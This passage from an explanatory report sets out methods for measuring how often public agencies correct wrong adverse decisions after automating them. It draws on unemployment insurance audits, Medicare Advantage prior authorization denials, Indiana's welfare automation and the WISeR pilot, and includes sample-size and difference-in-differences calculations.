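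The programme also publishes an "adjusted" rate, which leaves out improper denials that the state had already corrected, on appeal or by itself. The two rates together give a correction rate. In the U.S. Department of Labor's specimen report for a fictitious state, 11.55% of denials for low earnings were improper and 10.55% were improper and still uncorrected:

Correction rate = (11.55 − 10.55) ÷ 11.55 = 9%

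But that report covers 128 cases, so the one-point difference amounts to about one corrected denial. Pooling all the states would provide a larger sample. The figure would also miss any appeal that succeeded after the investigation, but checking the same files again a year later would catch those. Investigators also consider only the ground on which the state denied the claim, so a worker they find was wrongly denied might still have been ineligible on another ground.

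A one-off study can check whether insurers' denials were correct. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Experts in Medicare's coverage rules examined 247 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and passed medical questions to a physician. If that physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the denial could count as wrong.

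The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. One insurer had refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a restriction that Medicare does not impose. In 2.8% of all the denials, the insurer had wrongly refused the request and then reversed its decision within three months. Insurers therefore corrected about 21% of their wrong denials in that time (2.8 divided by 13.3). The sample contained only about 33 wrong denials, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 40%.

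Insurers reversed every wrong denial in this sample that patients or doctors appealed, so the losses occurred because most people did not appeal. The error rate may be an underestimate, because one physician could uphold a denial but three had to agree that it was wrong. The physicians could also see the insurer's reasons, which may have influenced them.

The 2.8% is also less than half of the roughly 6% of denials that insurers reversed on appeal in 2019. The comparison is rough because the sample covers only one week and some insurers, but it suggests that many of the reversed denials were justified on the original papers. Counting every reversal as a corrected error would then overstate the correction rate.

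A better design takes separate samples of unchallenged, upheld and overturned decisions. Reviewers should not know which group a file belongs to or what the first official decided. In this invented example, an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year.

| | Decisions | Files re-decided | Found wrong | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not challenged | 97,000 | 400 | 40 | 9,700 |
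| Challenged and upheld | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| Challenged and overturned | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 900 |

The correction rate is 900 ÷ 11,000, or about 8%. The agency's published overturn rate would be 33%.

The number of unchallenged files to re-decide depends on the expected share of wrong decisions (*p*) and the acceptable margin of error (*m*):

Sample size = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

If about 10% are wrong and a margin of three points is acceptable, this gives 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² = 384 files, or about 400. In the invented agency, the correction rate would then lie between about 6.5% and 11%, before allowing for uncertainty in the two smaller samples. That is precise enough to show that the agency corrects few of its errors, but not to detect a small change.

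Reviewers also need a legal standard. In 2014, independent reviewers who followed the highest Dutch court would have approved most of the childcare decisions. Where lower courts, lawyers or the agency's own advisers dispute a rule, reviewers should decide each file under both readings. The difference between the two error rates would show how many people a change in the law would affect.

### Comparing offices that automate at different dates

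Re-deciding a sample measures the correction rate but does not explain a change in it. Agencies often introduce software in some offices before others, and researchers can use this to find the cause. For example, if an agency automates half of its offices, researchers can measure the correction rate in both halves a year before and a year after automation.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
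| Offices that automated | 6% | 3% | −3 points |
| Other offices | 6% | 5% | −1 point |
| Difference attributed to automation | | | −2 points |

The one-point fall in the other offices suggests that one of the three points had a different cause, such as a legal aid cut that affected everyone. Subtracting it leaves a two-point effect, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all three points to the software. The subtraction assumes that the automated offices would also have fallen by one point without the software, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

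Researchers can't observe what would have happened in those offices without the software, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. They should also ask how managers chose the offices. If managers automated the busiest offices first because appeals there were already piling up, those offices' figures might have fallen further than the others' even without the software. Choosing the order at random would remove this problem.

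Indiana's attempt to automate its welfare offices shows how the method works. Between October 2007 and May 2008, the state moved 59 of its 92 counties, in three waves, to a system run by IBM. Online forms, call centres and a computerised queue of tasks replaced personal caseworkers, although state officials still made the final decisions. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system performed badly, which left the other 33 counties for comparison.

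Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the two groups using records of nearly three million recipients. After a year, enrolment in the automated counties was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been for food assistance, 24% lower for cash aid to families and 4% lower for Medicaid. Refusal notices never identified the applicant's mistake, so many people did not know what to correct. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower.

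The automated counties were poorer and more rural because the state chose to leave the largest counties until later. Wu and Meyer excluded the two most populous counties from the comparison. They also showed that food assistance enrolment in the remaining automated and non-automated counties had moved in parallel for 18 years before the change. This makes a causal effect credible, though the effect is of the whole package and not of the software alone.

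The study measured enrolment, so it cannot show how many refusals were wrong or how many people challenged them. But it gives some idea of who was affected. Applicants the system deterred or refused at the start tended to be less needy, while people who lost benefits at a renewal check tended to be needier. An average across both stages would have hidden this difference, so the gap between social groups should be measured separately for new claims and renewals.

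When offices automate over several years, a simple statistical model may use those that automated early as the comparison for those that follow. If the harm in the early offices is still growing, the model will understate the harm in the later ones. Comparing each wave only with offices that have not yet automated avoids this. In Indiana the problem was small because all three waves came within eight months.

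WISeR, the Medicare pilot in six states, offers another opportunity. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency chose the states partly for "comparison feasibility", and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. But records obtained by EFF, the digital rights group, show that Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was fully working. A study that assumed the software was fully working in Ohio from the official start date in January would probably underestimate its effect.

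Unemployment insurance may offer the best existing data for such a comparison, since every state must audit its denials and states replace their software at different times. Researchers would have to record when each state automated which decisions and follow the audited claims to the end of any appeal.

Detecting a two-point effect takes far more files than measuring one agency's error rate. Suppose 10% of adverse decisions in the invented example are wrong. With 400 re-decided files per group in each period, the effect would have a margin of error of nearly three points, too wide to distinguish a two-point effect from no effect. With 2,000 files per group in each period, or 8,000 in all, the margin would be about 1.3 points. Re-deciding 8,000 files at the pace of the Danish checks would take between 4,000 and 24,000 hours, or roughly two to thirteen people working for a year.

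Even this assumes that each file provides independent information. If one manager's instructions affect every case in an office, researchers can learn little more from 2,000 files from two offices than that the two offices differ. They would learn much more from the same number of files spread over many offices.

The groups can also affect each other. If automated offices send more appeals to a tribunal that serves both groups, people refused by the other offices will wait longer too. Time to remedy would then increase in both groups, and the comparison would understate the harm. Researchers could avoid this by comparing regions with separate tribunals.

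### How the numbers can mislead

An agency can improve its figures without correcting more errors. Settling the strongest cases before a ruling, as the Australian government tried to do, lowers the overturn rate and prevents a precedent. The agency can also discourage appeals by adding stages or demanding new evidence.

Targets for speed can have a similar effect. Wu and Meyer, citing the writer Virginia Eubanks, report that Indiana's call centre workers sometimes recommended refusing an application early to make their processing times look better. The applicants then had to appeal or start again.

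Payment rules can create such an incentive too. According to Hanson, Congress's auditors found that WISeR companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim." A company could therefore gain when a doctor gives up after a wrongful refusal. CMS adjusts that pay for quality, but EFF says low scores cut it by only 5% to 10%.

Random re-decision is harder to manipulate, because the agency does not choose the files and the sample includes people it discouraged from appealing. The agency should report settlements, withdrawals and dismissals separately to help reveal strategic settlements. In a June 2026 letter to CMS, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked for the number of WISeR requests dismissed in each state, and the main reasons, alongside the numbers approved and refused.

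An agency could still keep people out of the sample by never recording a decision. It might tell applicants on its website that they are ineligible without recording a refusal, or use a form so demanding that they abandon it. Reviewers should therefore also sample abandoned and rejected applications, and contact some of the applicants.

Combining the indicators into one score would hide which step had failed, as the inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay show. The appeal and overturn rates for the two kinds of hospital come from Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association, which campaigns against excessive prior authorization. The last column is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

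| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | about 33% | 43% | 14% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | about 33% | 36% | 12% |

The inspector general was especially worried about skilled nursing, even though it ranks best in the last column, because when 95% of appeals succeed, many of the 82% of denials that nobody appealed may have been wrong too. The main problem may be that too few people appeal. For the hospitals, it is unclear from the figures whether the denials were more often right or the reviewers were stricter. Re-deciding a sample of cases would help answer both questions.

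AI-written claims cause a different problem. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and 100 people appeal, of whom 50 win. Appeals then double to 200 because of chatbots, but still only 50 succeed. The appeal rate has doubled and the overturn rate has halved, from 50% to 25%, while the correction rate is still 5%. Someone could report a revival of contestation from the appeal rate alone, or a collapse from the overturn rate alone.

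Comparing offices deals with most of this problem, since chatbots became available to everyone at the same time. The comparison would fail if people refused by software were more likely to use chatbots. Appeal forms should therefore include a question about AI use, as the Australian workplace tribunal plans to do.

### What would count as erosion

Researchers and agencies should agree on the criteria, including the smallest change that matters, before seeing any results. Otherwise each side could pick the indicator that suits it. The criteria below use a change of one percentage point in the correction rate over two years. The period is that long because the first few months of a new system are often chaotic. Both thresholds are judgments, and an agency with a much higher correction rate might choose a larger percentage-point change.

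| Conclusion | Pattern of results |
|---|---|
| Erosion in individual cases | For two years, the correction rate falls at least one point further in automated offices than in comparable ones, and the margin of error excludes zero |
| Erosion in rule correction | After successful challenges, agencies correct a smaller share of automated rules within a year than before, with no similar fall for rules that staff apply |
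| Improvement | For two years, the correction rate rises at least one point relative to comparable offices, the margin of error excludes zero, and errors left standing do not increase |
| No erosion large enough to matter | The margin of error rules out a relative fall of one point or more |
| Nothing settled | Only the appeal or overturn rate changes, the margin includes both no effect and a serious loss, the offices were already diverging, or another reform arrived with the software |

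In the invented comparison, a fall of two points with a margin of 1.3 would count as erosion if it lasted. With a margin of three points, the same fall would not show whether erosion had occurred. An agency that re-decides too few files to tell should not be able to claim that its software has passed the test.

A system can meet the criterion for erosion and still leave fewer people with a wrong decision, if software prevents most mistakes but people rarely get the rest corrected. An agency in this position would have good reason to keep the software and spend some of the savings on helping people appeal.
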